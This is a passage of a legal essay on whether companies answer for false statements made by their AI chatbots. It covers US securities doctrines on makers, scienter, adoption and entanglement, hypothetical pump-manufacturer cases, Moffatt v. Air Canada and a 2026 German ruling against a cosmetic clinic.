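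The manufacturer also decided whether and how to communicate the answer. It put the chatbot on the page, let it reply without review, and can switch it off at any time. The developer could cut off access to the model, but only in the way a printing firm can refuse a customer. A vendor that filters out doubtful replies has more control, but it normally does so for the deployer, and under *Janus* someone who "prepares or publishes a statement on behalf of another" is not the maker.

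An investor would also attribute the answer to the manufacturer, whose name and logo are on the page. A name like "Sam" doesn't change this, just as "Kingmaker" didn't in *Galena*. Even if small print named the developer of the chatbot's model, few investors would think the developer was announcing the pump order.

The deployer is therefore the most likely maker of the statement, and the developer the least likely. The developer resembles Thomas's speechwriter, except that it has never seen the statement. The judge in *Galena* held that only one of several separate companies can have the final say over a statement, so an investor who establishes that the deployer made it has probably ruled out the developer. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also a deployer and can't use this argument.

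The manufacturer's best reply is that nobody exercised authority over this sentence. The Fund's trustees could have read the prospectuses before filing them, and Galena's officers allegedly did read the articles. No one at the manufacturer could have read the chatbot's sentence beforehand, because it did not exist until the investor asked. Thomas wrote that one makes a statement "by stating it", and it is hard to name a person who stated the chatbot's sentence. The blog posts in *Galena* also offer the manufacturer some support, because the judge could not tell who had made them without knowing who had approved them.

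This argument is serious but probably fails. Under *Janus*, the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, and Thomas did not ask whether the trustees had used theirs. Breyer suspected that the board knew little or nothing about the falsity of the prospectuses, but the majority still treated the Fund as the maker. The manufacturer could have had someone approve every reply, but it chose instant answers. The blog posts also had another plausible maker, DreamTeam. If the manufacturer did not make the chatbot's sentence, a court would have to accept that a statement on a company's own page, under its own name, had no maker. A judge determined to limit private suits might accept that, so the point remains open.

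The manufacturer would have a much weaker argument if the model had drafted a press release and an executive had approved it. That executive would be in the same position as Galena's officers.

### A falsehood that nobody knew about

An investor who proves that the manufacturer made the statement must still prove scienter. Under US law, the complaint must state facts that support a strong inference of scienter for each false statement, and the inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. This standard is difficult to meet here because the innocent explanation, that the software made a mistake, is very plausible.

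Courts also disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's. In *Galena*, the judge attributed the officers' and directors' knowledge to the company. Several of the directors had allegedly sold most or all of their shares within a few weeks, while the articles were pushing up the price. In *Southland* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a narrower approach, looking at the officials who issued or approved the statement or supplied information for it. In *Omnicare* (2014), the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan, also counted senior managers who tolerated a false statement after the company issued it.

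Some judges will infer that a company had scienter without identifying a guilty individual. In the *Tellabs* litigation in 2008, Judge Richard Posner gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when the real number was zero. A court could infer that somebody senior must have known. Courts have mostly resisted a more radical version of collective scienter, which would add together what different employees know even if no one employee knew enough to commit fraud.

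None of these approaches fits the Gulf contract well. The manufacturer's sales director knows the contract doesn't exist, but not that the chatbot has told an investor it does. Fraud requires somebody who knows both things, or is reckless about them. No official approved the sentence, so *Southland* does not help the investor. Posner's inference doesn't help either, because he assumed that senior people would have approved so dramatic an announcement, and no one approves a chatbot's replies.

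A court could find scienter by combining the director's knowledge with the chatbot's output. But somebody at a company nearly always knows the truth about its business, so this approach would turn almost every hallucination about that business into fraud, which would amount to strict liability.

Breyer worried about guilty managers behind an innocent board, but when a chatbot makes the statement, the managers may be innocent too. The subtitle of Hall's (2026) *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, "The Vanishing Defendant", fits this situation.

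Proving reliance would also be difficult. Investors can rely on the market price only if the false statement was public, and the chatbot gave its answer to one person. Unless the answer spread, the investor would have to show that he relied on it himself, and he could not sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares that week.

### Recklessness and earlier complaints

Most courts accept recklessness as scienter. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a post on the blog California Corporate & Securities Law, quotes a common definition of recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The danger must have been either known to the defendant or so obvious that he "must have been aware of it". The post suggests that courts may have to decide whether it is reckless to use AI to draft disclosure documents at all.

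Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, discussed the same problem in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a talk he gave at Yale Law School in February 2024, speaking for himself rather than the agency. He borrowed a distinction between programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm. If someone sets a model to deceive the public, the harm is programmable and the conduct is plainly fraud. For predictable harm, he would ask whether the deployer knowingly or recklessly disregarded foreseeable risks. To judge that, he would look at what guardrails it had, whether it tested the model before launch and kept monitoring it, and whether it allowed for hallucinations. He thought most deception would be programmable or predictable, and left truly unpredictable harm largely to the courts.

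This is sensible advice for deployers, but it is only of limited help in proving fraud. Everyone who deploys a language model knows that it sometimes invents things, and if that knowledge were enough, every deployment would be reckless. An investor would have a much better case if the manufacturer's own tests had shown the chatbot inventing contracts and the manufacturer had launched it anyway to be ready for the annual meeting. A manufacturer that ran no tests was careless, but a court may not consider this an extreme departure from ordinary care. In the Galectin case, the Eleventh Circuit cited a Texas decision in which executives' general knowledge of a promotional campaign did not support an inference of scienter. General knowledge that chatbots make mistakes seems to be no stronger evidence of scienter.

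Earlier complaints are better evidence. Suppose that on Monday an investor writes that the Gulf contract does not exist. The head of investor relations reads the message but leaves the chatbot running, and on Thursday it gives another investor the same answer. Somebody senior now knows both the truth and what the chatbot is telling people. A court that follows *Omnicare* might count her knowledge as the company's. *Lorenzo* might also apply to her, but Lorenzo sent his emails himself. It is less clear that leaving a chatbot running counts as sending investors a false statement with intent to defraud.

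The complaint may also create a duty to correct Monday's answer. In *CytRx*, King cited cases holding that a defendant who unknowingly makes a false statement must correct it once it learns the truth. This duty applies only to a defendant's own statements, so the manufacturer has another reason to deny being the maker. If it is the maker, its chat logs may show exactly whom it needs to tell.

However, complaints are limited evidence of what a company knew. A complaint may reach only a junior support worker, whose knowledge many courts would not attribute to the company. A complaint about one false answer does not prove that anybody knew about a different one, such as an invented contract with someone else. Relying on complaints also gives deployers some reason not to look for errors.

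### Liability without intent

Investors do not always have to prove scienter. *Liabilities Under the Federal Securities Laws* (Vizcarrondo and Wilson, 2023) describes Sections 11 and 12 of the Securities Act of 1933 as imposing essentially strict liability on companies making public offerings. Section 11 covers the registration statement, which a company files before it offers shares to the public. Suppose an AI system drafts part of the pump manufacturer's registration statement and inserts the Gulf contract, and nobody notices. According to Hurt, buyers would have to show that the statement was false and material and trace their shares to that offering, but would not need to prove scienter, reliance or causation. Directors and underwriters, but not the company, could defend themselves by showing that they had investigated carefully.

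The manufacturer could therefore owe investors large damages for a false sentence in its registration statement but nothing under Rule 10b-5 if the same sentence appeared in a chat window.

The SEC has more options than private investors. Some claims under Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act require only negligence, so the SEC could rely on evidence of poor testing or monitoring without showing that anyone meant to deceive. The law firm Carlton Fields also reports, in *Must the "Maker" of a False Statement have "Ultimate Authority"*, that the Eleventh Circuit has been reluctant to apply the maker test to that section.

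Gensler mentioned a 2023 Senate bill that would have made anyone who deploys an AI model liable for what it does, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He called this "essentially" strict liability, but the exception makes it closer to negligence, except that the deployer has to prove it was careful. Such a rule seems a better response to the Gulf contract than stretching the law of fraud, because a court could compensate the investor without finding that anyone at the manufacturer was dishonest. Outside securities law, a German court in Hamm has held a deployer liable for its chatbot's false statements without requiring fault.

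## Applying adoption and entanglement to AI output

American courts developed adoption and entanglement for reports that people wrote. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision, as of June 2026, on whether a company answers for what its website chatbot wrongly tells consumers. Anyone who wants to apply the two doctrines to a chatbot therefore has to argue by analogy:

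1. A company answers for an outsider's statement if it was deeply involved in preparing the statement or endorsed it.
2. A deployer is involved in preparing its chatbot's answers, through the system prompt, the documents and any filters, and it endorses the answers by presenting them under its own name.
3. The deployer therefore answers for them.

No US court seems to have accepted this argument. Judges and lawyers elsewhere have endorsed parts of it, and the rest is extrapolation from the analyst cases.

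### Testing the premises

The first premise is sounder for adoption than for entanglement. Meister describes a spectrum from reports that analysts write alone to reports that the company essentially writes. Courts have never agreed on the point at which a company becomes answerable, and *Janus* strengthened the position of judges who require nearly complete control by the company.

Adoption has fared better than entanglement, including outside securities law. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that a claim for negligent misstatement over a chatbot's words will generally need a person who made the statement, adopted it, or had it made on their behalf. German courts apply a similar idea, that a party can make content its own. Entanglement has no obvious counterpart outside US securities law, so a court applying other law would probably treat a deployer's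 involvement as evidence of adoption and not as a separate ground for liability.

The second premise first concerns how a statement is prepared. Liggett's officials read drafts that contained the forecast and did not object to it. A deployer sees no drafts of a chatbot's answers, but it decides what the chatbot may discuss, supplies the facts and can tell it to refuse whole subjects. The deployer therefore has a lot of influence over the answers in general but very little over any particular answer.

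A hotel might load its chatbot with room rates and check-in times and instruct it to act as a friendly concierge. A guest asks about the nearby beach, and the chatbot replies that lifeguards patrol it all year, when in fact they leave in September. Some judges read *Elkind* as depending on the kind of information the company handled. On that reading, the hotel had no part in this answer, though it would have had a part in a wrong answer about rates. Other judges, who look at the impression a company's habits create, would be harder on the hotel because it set up a chatbot that answers whatever guests ask about the area.

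The second reading seems better suited to language models, because they answer questions on subjects nobody prepared them for. If responsibility depended on the information a deployer supplied, the deployer could reduce its responsibility by supplying less, and its chatbot would then have to guess more often.

A company can be answerable without entanglement when its own documents are wrong. If the hotel's price list contains an error and the chatbot repeats it, the hotel has misinformed the guest through the chatbot, much as a company can mislead investors through an honest analyst.

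If involvement makes a company answerable, a deployer that filters replies carefully is more exposed than one that doesn't. The Taskforce's view of software updates has the same drawback, because an application developer that has issued updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman acknowledges the perverse incentive but expects developers to worry more that failing to update will cause harm and bring claims. Dropping filters also wouldn't help deployers of branded chatbots, because their name would still be on the answers.

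That name is the main evidence of endorsement. In the Taskforce's example, as Slaughter and May describes it, a business represents the information and facilities on its website, including any chatbot, as authorized. A court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf. The SEC's factors for links support the same conclusion, since nothing on the page indicates to visitors that the source has changed.

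A&O Shearman reports that a provider may be less likely to count as the maker or adopter of output if it clearly labels that output as AI-generated and unreviewed. Even then, the provider may be making implied claims about the tool's accuracy or how it developed and tested the tool.

The second premise therefore mostly holds for a chatbot that uses the deployer's name, but more because of endorsement than because of preparation.

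### Is there a third party at all?

Adoption and entanglement both assume that someone other than the company made the statement. A chatbot is arguably not a separate speaker but an instrument of its deployer, as DeMott argued of programs in general. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) compares it to a construction worker's hammer. Similarly, the court in Hamm treated a chatbot's answers as the business's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. If this view is right, a court dealing with a branded chatbot would not need to apply either doctrine.

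Applying adoption and entanglement to AI output might even do harm. A customer who argues that an airline adopted its chatbot's words seems to concede that the words were originally someone else's. Desai and Riedl warn that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. They consider Air Canada's attempt to present its chatbot as a separate legal entity "quite predictable" and think nobody should encourage it.

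She can avoid the concession by using adoption only as a fallback. Her main argument is that the chatbot's words are the airline's own. If the court disagrees, she can point out that companies are sometimes answerable even for the statements of independent analysts, who, unlike a chatbot on the airline's website, have their own employers, opinions and reputations. On this argument, the airline loses whether or not the court regards the chatbot as separate.

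The hammer comparison also doesn't explain whose statement a chatbot's output is. Liability for a window broken by a worker's hammer doesn't require anyone to have made a statement, but misrepresentation does, and ruling out the chatbot as the speaker doesn't identify who the speaker is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses *Garcia*, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The plaintiff's complaint held the company responsible for its chatbot's words, while the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. The company's argument is much less plausible when a customer has only asked a business about its refund policy, but we still need to explain why the answer counts as the business's statement, and endorsement is a reasonable explanation.

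### Approving a system and approving a sentence

A more serious difficulty is that people normally read what they endorse. A finance director who tells an analyst that the company agrees with the analyst's final draft knows what the draft contains. A deployer approves a system, perhaps months before a customer asks a question, and nobody at the company approves the sentence she receives. Under Meister's bright-line rule, no live chatbot reply could qualify.

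Whether a company adopts an AI system's statements by approving the system depends on the purpose of adoption. If the purpose is to hold companies to their decisions, approving the system is not enough, because the company has made no decision about the particular statement. If the purpose is to protect people who reasonably believe that a company stands behind a statement, whether the company has read it matters much less. The SEC's guidance on links, in the Federal Register (2008), is closer to the second view because it focuses on what visitors would reasonably infer.

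A branded chatbot is much like a hypothetical box on the pump manufacturer's website, headed "Our outlook", that automatically displays each new report by one friendly analyst. Nobody at the company would have read a report before it appeared, but investors would still take it for the company's outlook because the company had labeled it that way.

Lawyers and judges in Europe have also accepted that a company can be answerable for text nobody at the company has read. The Taskforce accepts this even for deceit, where state of mind matters most. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks people must have been sufficiently involved in the parameters, objectives or deployment of the AI communication, but need not have reviewed the particular output. Slaughter and May reports that a company might be liable for defamation either because somebody reviewed the text or because the company deployed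 the AI system to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a Munich court held Google had made its AI search summaries its own, partly because Google controls the algorithms.

A deployer does not necessarily endorse everything its chatbot produces. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that the scope of a provider's duty will depend heavily on what the provider represents the chatbot can do, and adoption should probably have a similar limit. If the manufacturer offers a chatbot for finding spare parts and an investor asks it about next year's profits, the investor has less reason to think that the company endorses the reply.

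A user who tricks a chatbot into making a statement can't reasonably infer that the company approves of it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a car dealership whose chatbot made a promise after a user exploited a significant flaw in its design. The dealership did not have to keep the promise.

Testing brings approving a system closer to approving a particular statement. Suppose a deployer tests a chatbot on 1,000 sample questions before launch and gets 30 false answers. If the errors are scattered over 30 subjects, the deployer knows that about 3% of answers to similar questions will be false. At 50,000 questions a month, that is around 1,500 false answers, but the deployer can't predict what any of them will be. If instead 25 of the 30 errors overstate the refund period, launching the chatbot unchanged comes close to approving that false statement. The deployer endorses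 the chatbot to the same extent in both cases, but would find it much harder to deny carelessness or recklessness in the second.

### Borrowing from fraud law

A customer can borrow adoption from securities law without also having to prove scienter, because attribution and fault are separate questions. Securities fraud requires scienter, but consumer law often holds a business liable for a false statement regardless of fault.

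The two areas of law also have different purposes. Securities judges have had practical reasons to keep attribution narrow. Meister links the strict requirements partly to the growth of securities litigation, and notes that Oracle stopped discussing its prospects with analysts after facing nineteen securities fraud suits in 1990. One inflated forecast can move a share price and lead to a claim on behalf of everyone who bought that month. A wrong answer about a refund usually costs one customer a modest sum, and she relied on the answer itself rather than on a market price.

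These differences are a reason to use a broader test in consumer cases than the Fourth Circuit's complete-control test. But combining broad attribution with liability without fault makes even a careful deployer pay for its chatbot's errors. This seems tolerable when the errors are mistaken refunds that a business can budget for. It is harsher when one wrong answer about, say, a pump's pressure limit could ruin a customer's factory.

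### Seven cases

For a branded chatbot, the analogy to adoption and entanglement mostly supports a result that courts can reach more simply. It is more useful when an independent outsider comes between the company and the reader, because the company can then truthfully say that it was not operating the AI system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the Taskforce left open how to attribute damage when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to it. Entanglement is at least a reason to ask who supplied the facts and who could have stopped the answer.

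These cases use the pump manufacturer to illustrate the range. In each, an AI system produces a false statement about the company or its products, and the only issue is whether the company is answerable for it. "Own conduct" is the approach taken in Hamm. The branded support bot resembles the Hamm chatbot, but the other verdicts are extrapolations.

| Case | Own conduct | Entanglement | Adoption | Maker |
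| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support bot under the company's name | Yes | Usually, at least on subjects the company prepared it for | Yes | Probably |
| Vendor's bot under the vendor's name, on the company's page | Unclear | Yes if the company supplied documents or instructions | Probably, unless the page clearly separates the two | Whichever company has the final say over answers |
| Link to an outside AI system's summary of the company's results | No | No, unless the company wrote the request | Depends on how the company chose and introduced the link | No |
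| Investor-relations bot discussing earnings | Yes | Yes if the company supplied forecasts or lets the bot discuss them | Yes | Probably |
| Independent assistant describing the company unasked | No | No | No | No |
| Employee repeating the support bot's false answer | Yes, through the employee | Unnecessary | Yes if the employee presents it as fact | Probably, if the employee spoke for the company |
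| Company silent about a recurring error by its own bot | Yes | Stronger than before | Yes, and harder to deny | Probably, with better evidence of scienter |

The vendor's bot is the hardest to classify. Suppose it appears on the manufacturer's product page, with the vendor's name and logo, and tells a farmer that a pump can handle seawater. If the manufacturer supplied the manuals and approved the settings, it was involved in preparing the answer. If it only pasted in a line of code and left the rest to the vendor, the farmer has to argue that the manufacturer adopted the answer. The vendor's logo may not protect the manufacturer, because the SEC thought that displaying outside material within a company's own page makes confusion more likely. The farmer also came to the manufacturer's website to ask about its pump. A prominent notice that the manufacturer doesn't check the answers would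 help its defense, but would also give customers little reason to use the bot.

The vendor might be answerable too. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce doubts that an application's developer makes statements to a chatbot's users, and expects courts to focus on the company using the chatbot. The case is less clear when a vendor puts its own name on the answers. In the car dealership example, the vendor, Fullpath, accepted accountability for the flaw in the chatbot's design. That does not settle who made the statement, because a vendor can owe its customer compensation for a badly designed product even if the customer is the one answerable to the public.

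If the manufacturer links to a saved copy of an outside assistant's summary of its annual results, the SEC's guidance applies almost unchanged, because the text is fixed. If the manufacturer tried three assistants and linked to the only summary that overstated its profit, it has probably adopted that summary.

Other links make the assistant write a new summary for each visitor. The manufacturer can't have selected that text, but if the link contains an instruction such as "explain why this was a record year", the manufacturer has helped to prepare every resulting summary. This is close to the original sense of entanglement, though a strict court would still require the manufacturer to have had more control.

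If the manufacturer instead copied the summary onto its own page under the heading "The year at a glance", it would be presenting the summary as its own. The Federal Register guidance advises companies to label summaries as summaries and to tell readers where to find the full information, but neither step would excuse a false profit figure.

An investor-relations bot's statements are easier to attribute to the manufacturer, but the bot is risky to run. Suppose it tells an investor that the company will earn $5 a share, when the finance director expects $3. US law gives some protection to forecasts, but Meister explains that the speaker must identify them as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings, not boilerplate. The bot would presumably have to meet these requirements in every conversation.

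A correct answer could also cause trouble. If the manufacturer has given the bot internal documents and it correctly answers $3, it has given one investor inside information. Under Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure, a company that unintentionally reveals material information to some investors must promptly make it public. Liggett's officials had to avoid misleading the market or leaking information to it, but only during a handful of meetings. The manufacturer's bot could do either at any hour, and the company wouldn't know until someone read the logs.

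Even a bland reply from the company's bot, such as that the company is "comfortable with current estimates", carries some risk, because a court that follows *Burlington Coat Factory* might treat it as ratifying reports that human analysts wrote. The safest policy is probably to refuse to comment on forecasts, as Liggett did.

The manufacturer is not involved when an independent assistant tells a stranger that the manufacturer's pumps won a safety award. Meister cites *Milberg* (1970), in which a New York federal court held that companies should not have to police everything written about them. The result changes if the manufacturer posts a screenshot of the answer on its website, which would be adoption. It also changes if the manufacturer invented the award and planted the claim on other websites for assistants to find. The conduit theory would then fit better, because the falsehood originated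 with the manufacturer.

A salesperson who copies the chatbot's seawater claim into an email has made the statement himself, so the case is hardly about AI any more. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce thinks an employer can be vicariously liable for what an employee does with an AI tool. If the salesperson added that he was only quoting the company's bot and hadn't checked the claim, this would do little for the manufacturer, which is responsible for its own bot anyway. The disclaimer would matter more if he were quoting an outside assistant, because he might then be merely passing on a text about which he has no knowledge or belief.

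### Silence about a recurring error

A company that learns an independent AI assistant keeps making the same mistake can stay silent for the same reason that the company in *Electronic Specialty* could ignore a newspaper's error. If the mistake comes from the company's own bot, the statement was probably the company's before anybody complained, and silence mainly makes the company look more at fault.

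The manufacturer could adopt the vendor bot's false answer by leaving the bot in place after learning of the error. Suppose the manufacturer did not configure the bot, and customers are told that the vendor is independent. A customer then reports the seawater error. The manufacturer could remove the bot that afternoon, but leaves it on the product page because it brings in sales. It is then knowingly offering its customers a false answer, and a court could reasonably treat that as implied endorsement. Notice plays a similar role in German law, under which, as Vetrugno explains, a conventional search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after somebody notifies it of a manifest infringement.

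The analyst cases give some support to this reasoning. Meister reads *Boston Technology* as allowing liability for failure to correct when a company entangled itself in a statement, knew it was false when made and did not tell investors. In *Alfus v. Pyramid Technology* (1991), a Californian judge held that a company that undertakes to pass on earnings forecasts through analysts' reports must correct wrong figures. An analyst publishes a report once, and the company may discover the mistake only afterwards, whereas a company with a recurring chatbot error knows about the falsehood before the next customer asks.

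Under the SEC's guidance in the Federal Register, a company does not make a new statement just because an old press release remains on its website, but it does if it affirmatively restates or reissues the contents. A chatbot that gives the seawater answer on Monday and again on Thursday generates it twice, for two different people. Thursday's answer therefore looks more like a restatement than like an old page that someone has found.

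The manufacturer can object that it did nothing affirmative on Thursday, which is a fair point under Rule 10b-5, where courts read "make" narrowly. The objection is less persuasive elsewhere, because the manufacturer set up the bot so that nobody would have to act.

How soon silence counts as endorsement must depend on the circumstances. If a complaint arrives on a Sunday night and gets no response until Monday morning, the delay is very little evidence of endorsement. But if managers discuss the error at three weekly meetings and decide that a fix can wait for the next software release, they have chosen to leave that specific falsehood in place, which is nearly the same as approving the sentence itself and not just the system that produced it.

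Fixing the error may take more than blocking one reply. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the Munich court did not think it was enough for Google to switch off the particular AI answer, because the system might generate similar content again. That ruling concerned an injunction, but its reasoning also applies here. A manufacturer that learns its bot wrongly recommends a pump for seawater should expect the bot to recommend it for harbors and fishing boats too. The manufacturer would have less reason to expect a mistake about the warranty.

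Some companies might keep no logs, or send complaints to an inbox nobody reads, to avoid finding out what their AI systems have told people. In England this could backfire. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce suggests courts deciding disputes about causation can draw inferences or view a claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty.

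## Customer service chatbots: the rulings and the statutes

Air Canada and a German cosmetic medicine company each tried to avoid responsibility for a false answer by blaming the chatbot that gave it. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defense in 2024, and a German court rejected it in 2026 under a very different law. California and Utah have passed statutes that bar versions of this defense.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

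Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt took a screenshot of the answer.

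Moffatt also telephoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. Moffatt then bought an outward ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38, and applied for the refund on November 17. After weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and wrote the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay the refund.

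Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, treated the complaint as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt hadn't used the term. Moffatt had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
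- it made the representation negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the representation;
- that reliance caused a loss.

The only word on this list that concerns attribution is "its". Air Canada disputed attribution, arguing that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It gave no reason, and the argument is odd because businesses are ordinarily responsible for what their agents tell customers.

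The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's own description of the airline's implied argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot, though interactive, was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He thought it should have been obvious that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He cited one precedent for the elements of negligent misrepresentation and another for the measure of damages, but none for attributing the chatbot's statements to the airline.

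The finding of carelessness is just as brief. Rivers had no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. He relied on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. This comes close to inferring carelessness from the contradiction alone. Air Canada would have had a better defense if it could have proved that it regularly compared the chatbot's answers with its policies, but it offered no such evidence.

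It also tried to rely on its Domestic Tariff, the terms that apply to flights within Canada, but described the relevant terms without producing them. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know to produce them, and found the contractual defense unproven. He therefore did not decide whether an airline's terms could exclude liability for a chatbot's mistakes. Another company might succeed with this defense if it submits the contract as evidence.

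### The award and its limits

Rivers calculated what the flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges, and awarded Moffatt the difference of $650.88. He made two $10 errors, both in the airline's favor. Moffatt's tickets add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outward fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23, so the difference should have been $670.88. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which was the $650.88 award plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Rivers did not deduct the $200 coupon Air Canada had offered, because the airline couldn't show that Moffatt had accepted it.

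He described the damages as putting Moffatt where they would have been without the misrepresentation. But he also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. The award instead left Moffatt roughly where they would have been if the chatbot's answer had been true, which is what a court aims for when it enforces a promise.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal that decided it handles small claims and may accept evidence that a court would exclude, and its decisions do not bind other courts. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, predicts that small claims courts probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

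The decision may not concern AI in the current sense. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, discusses it under the heading of AI hallucinations, but Rivers did not find that the chatbot had hallucinated. He noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot used templates, as many did, a person wrote the sentence about 90 days, and *Moffatt* is an ordinary case about a website that contradicted itself. Rivers's reasoning also covers language models, since he thought the source of the information on a website made no difference, but he may not have had to consider text that no person had written.

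### Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick

The German case did involve such sentences. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers laser treatments, Botox and similar procedures. Its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. A chatbot on the company's website answered questions and booked appointments.

On April 3, 2025, a user asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. When asked which specialist title they held, it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. It offered to arrange an appointment after each answer.

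All three answers were false. Each used the German word *Facharzt*, which means a doctor who has completed recognized training in a field and passed an examination. Neither director had done so, and the second and third titles do not exist.

A week later a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a formal warning. The company switched the chatbot off at once and then had it revised. A new instruction in the prompt required neutral answers to questions containing the word *Facharzt*, and a filter removed the word from replies. The company admitted the mistake, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to pay €260 in costs or sign an undertaking that would make it liable to a penalty if the statements recurred. The association then sued.

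The case began in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, normally an appeal court, because German law sends this kind of consumer protection suit there first, as Härting explains. On May 12, 2026, the court granted everything the association had asked for (case 4 UKl 3/25).

### Why the chatbot was not a third party

Aesthetify's defense was more careful than Air Canada's. The company argued that the answers were not its own commercial conduct because no human had decided to give them. It said the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the error. The company added that an outside IT firm had built and configured the chatbot using only texts from Aesthetify's website and its answers to common questions, none of which had ever described the directors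 as specialists.

However, they had described some of Aesthetify's other doctors as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The model may have applied a true statement about one doctor to another, although the judges made no finding on this. If so, the error was fairly predictable, even if the company used only accurate texts, as it claimed.

The Unfair Competition Act applies to conduct that promotes a business's sales, and the judges read "conduct" as including the use of technical tools, so they didn't need to decide how the chatbot worked. They relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated contracts produced by an online generator as the act of the company behind it. Like the chatbot, the generator served each customer without human involvement, and in both cases the company had chosen to put the system into service.

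The comparison with the contract generator could be challenged on appeal. The generator assembled passages that people had written, so a lawyer could have read every clause before the website went live, which nobody can do with a language model's answers. The judges acknowledged that the chatbot might differ in this way but did not think it mattered, because both systems handled each request on their own. They also noted that the chatbot drew on material Aesthetify had given it.

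The decisive point for the judges was that Aesthetify was responsible for running the chatbot and could determine how it communicated with customers. As proof of this control, they cited how easily the company had stopped the false answers by adding the new instruction and the filter. They therefore regarded the chatbot as only a technical means by which Aesthetify spoke to potential patients. In their view, its autonomy showed at most that the company had not controlled each reply individually.

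The repair is good evidence that Aesthetify could control the chatbot's answers about specialist titles once it knew of the problem, but weaker evidence that it could control mistakes nobody has noticed. The filter is also narrow, since removing one word would not stop the chatbot from calling the directors "leading plastic surgeons".

In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent. They may use it to prove control, or that precautions were feasible, if the defendant disputes these. An American customer could therefore make the Hamm court's point about control if the company denied having control.

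Aesthetify also invoked a duty of care that requires businesses such as online marketplaces to take reasonable steps to stop their traders from breaking competition law. It argued that it had not breached any such duty because it could not have foreseen the false answers. The judges replied that this duty concerns infringements by third parties and that the chatbot was not a third party. Aesthetify had committed the infringement itself, so it did not matter whether the false answers were foreseeable. The judges also rejected a comparison with a 2013 ruling on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. That ruling concerned liability for contributing to an infringement, and courts no longer use this form of liability in unfair competition cases.

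According to Härting, a chatbot's answer counts as the deployer's own conduct as long as the deployer has sufficient influence over how it operates. This leaves some doubt about small businesses that subscribe to a chatbot whose settings they can't change. A hairdresser with such a chatbot can still remove it from her website, and the judges might well consider that enough influence. But they did not have to decide this, because Aesthetify could change its chatbot through its IT firm and was legally answerable for that firm's work.

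### Foreseeable and cheap to prevent

The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the duty of care had applied. People considering cosmetic procedures particularly want to know whether a doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported so many botched operations. Aesthetify must have known this, since it advertised its other doctors' titles, which it at first denied and admitted only eight days before the hearing. A careful business would therefore have expected the question and realized that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. Standards are also especially strict in health care. Because the chatbot had been easy to fix, Aesthetify could reasonably have made the same changes before launch.

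This alternative reasoning could save the judgment if the Federal Court of Justice disagrees about the third-party point, but it would help claimants less in other cases. If the chatbot had wrongly told a patient that the building had an underground car park, Aesthetify would be just as responsible under the court's main reasoning, provided the answer could influence someone's decision to book. Under the alternative reasoning, the company could argue that it had no particular reason to test questions about parking and that nobody's health was at stake.

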